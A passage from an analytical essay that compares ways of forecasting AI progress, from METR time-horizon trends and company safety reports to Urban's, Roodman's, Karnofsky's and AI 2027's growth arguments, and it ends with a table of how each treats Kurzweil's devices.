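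The month before, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, had instead reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. According to the report, AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models. His remark is compatible with the October finding, because AI can do a large share of the work while progress stays steady, for example if each advance is harder than the last.

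The difference between the two companies may also be real. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and its result for all developers together was 1.4, between a doubling and no change. The reports are good evidence that one leading company sped up in 2026, but weak evidence that the whole field did.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its chart in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse when the work required judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were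 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. They can't easily train it this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Time horizons for coding could therefore keep doubling while models' research judgement improves more slowly.

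*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

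If the companies measured tasks by the time their experienced staff need, METR's factor of 5 to 18 between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by only about 1.8 years, at one doubling every 131 days. More seriously, Naam found that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If it keeps growing, the real horizon is rising more slowly than the trend, and the delay will keep getting longer.

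### From shocked time travellers to world output

The other device, a list of events that converges on the present, is harder to find in this literature. Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution*, a popular 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why, links Kurzweil's books to later writing on AGI. Urban reproduced Kurzweil's chart of calculations per second per $1,000, with its labels for a mouse brain and a human brain, but replaced the list of events with a thought experiment.

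Urban wrote that someone brought from 1750 to 2015 might die of shock at modern life. To shock someone else as much by bringing him to 1750, that man would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, because a person from 1500 wouldn't be shocked enough. A hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban added that, if Kurzweil was right, the next change of this size might be complete by 2030.

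This is a milestone plot in words. The step from 12,000 BC to 1750 takes up about 98 percent of the time from 12,000 BC to 2015, and the step before it would take up nearly 90 percent of the time from its own start to 2015. On a chart, both dots would lie just below the diagonal where gap and age are equal. Urban does apply the same rule to every period, since each step has to be large enough for the shock to kill a visitor from its start. But nobody can measure a deadly shock, and he chose the dates himself. A reader in 1750 might well have thought a visitor from 1500 would be shocked enough to meet the rule.

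David Roodman, who had reviewed Cotra's draft, avoided lists of events altogether. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, he fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, back to 10,000 BC. Kwa and colleagues list his technical paper on the model among their references. Without its random part, the model is

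dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

where Y is gross world product and s and B are constants. Von Foerster's population equation has the same form. Roodman's estimate of B was about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent and the next doubling takes about a third less time. *AI 2027* assumed 10 percent less. Roodman also let the growth rate vary at random, which gave him a range of possible paths, and the median path became infinite in 2047.

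He didn't believe that output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could explode or collapse. He also noted that growth in recent decades had fallen below the model's predictions.

Roodman's model is less open to the charge of selection than any milestone list, because world product includes every good and service, whether or not a historian thinks it important. But nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so economists estimate it largely from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. So for most of its length, Roodman's curve repeats von Foerster's population curve, which failed when population growth peaked in the 1960s. The hope of a new acceleration rests on AI replacing people as the source of ideas.

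Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, built on both Roodman and Cotra in *The Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts from 2021. He used Roodman's history to show that today's growth is far from normal, then projected that growth forward at a constant rate. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth at the present rate must therefore end within 8,200 years, a short time compared with human history.

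Karnofsky's argument is unusually robust because it relies only on compound growth and a physical limit, not on selected events or an accelerating curve. But it gives very little information about dates, since the limit is 8,200 years away and nothing in the calculation singles out this century. To argue for this century, Karnofsky relied on AI forecasts, including Cotra's. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

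### Milestones moved into the future

*AI 2027* comes closest to reviving the list of milestones at ever-shorter intervals, but its milestones were still in the future when it was published. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and general superintelligence in December. The gaps are five months, three months and one month.

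The gaps between milestones shrink because AI 2027 assumes that each stage speeds up research more than the last, fivefold at the first and 2,000-fold at the fourth. The convergence is therefore an assumption of the scenario and can't serve as evidence for it. The list is better than Kurzweil's or Modis's in one respect: it describes each milestone before its date, so nobody can later merge that milestone with another event or move it to fit the line.

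None of the texts in the table below includes Kurzweil's log-log milestone plot. The plot now appears mainly in the work of Modis and of Korotayev and other scholars of Big History, who study the past from the Big Bang to the present as a single process. "Altered" means that a text uses a different quantity or form for the same purpose.

| Text | Log scale of computing | Human or animal yardstick | Growth faster than exponential | Converging list of events |
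|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 2015 | kept: speed for $1,000 | kept: mouse and human brains | kept: Kurzweil's law | altered: shocked time travellers |
| Cotra, 2020 | altered: total training operations | altered: a wide band of requirements | dropped | dropped |
| Roodman, 2020 | dropped: world output instead | dropped | altered: hyperbolic economic growth with random variation | dropped |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | altered: Cotra's forecast | altered: Cotra's forecast | altered: Roodman's economic history | dropped |
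| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | altered: effective compute | altered: stages of school | dropped from the main graph | dropped |
| METR, 2025 | dropped: task length instead | altered: human working time | dropped: exponential fit | dropped |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | dropped from the horizon curve | altered: human working time | kept in one case, and strengthened: infinite at a finite date | altered: future milestones |
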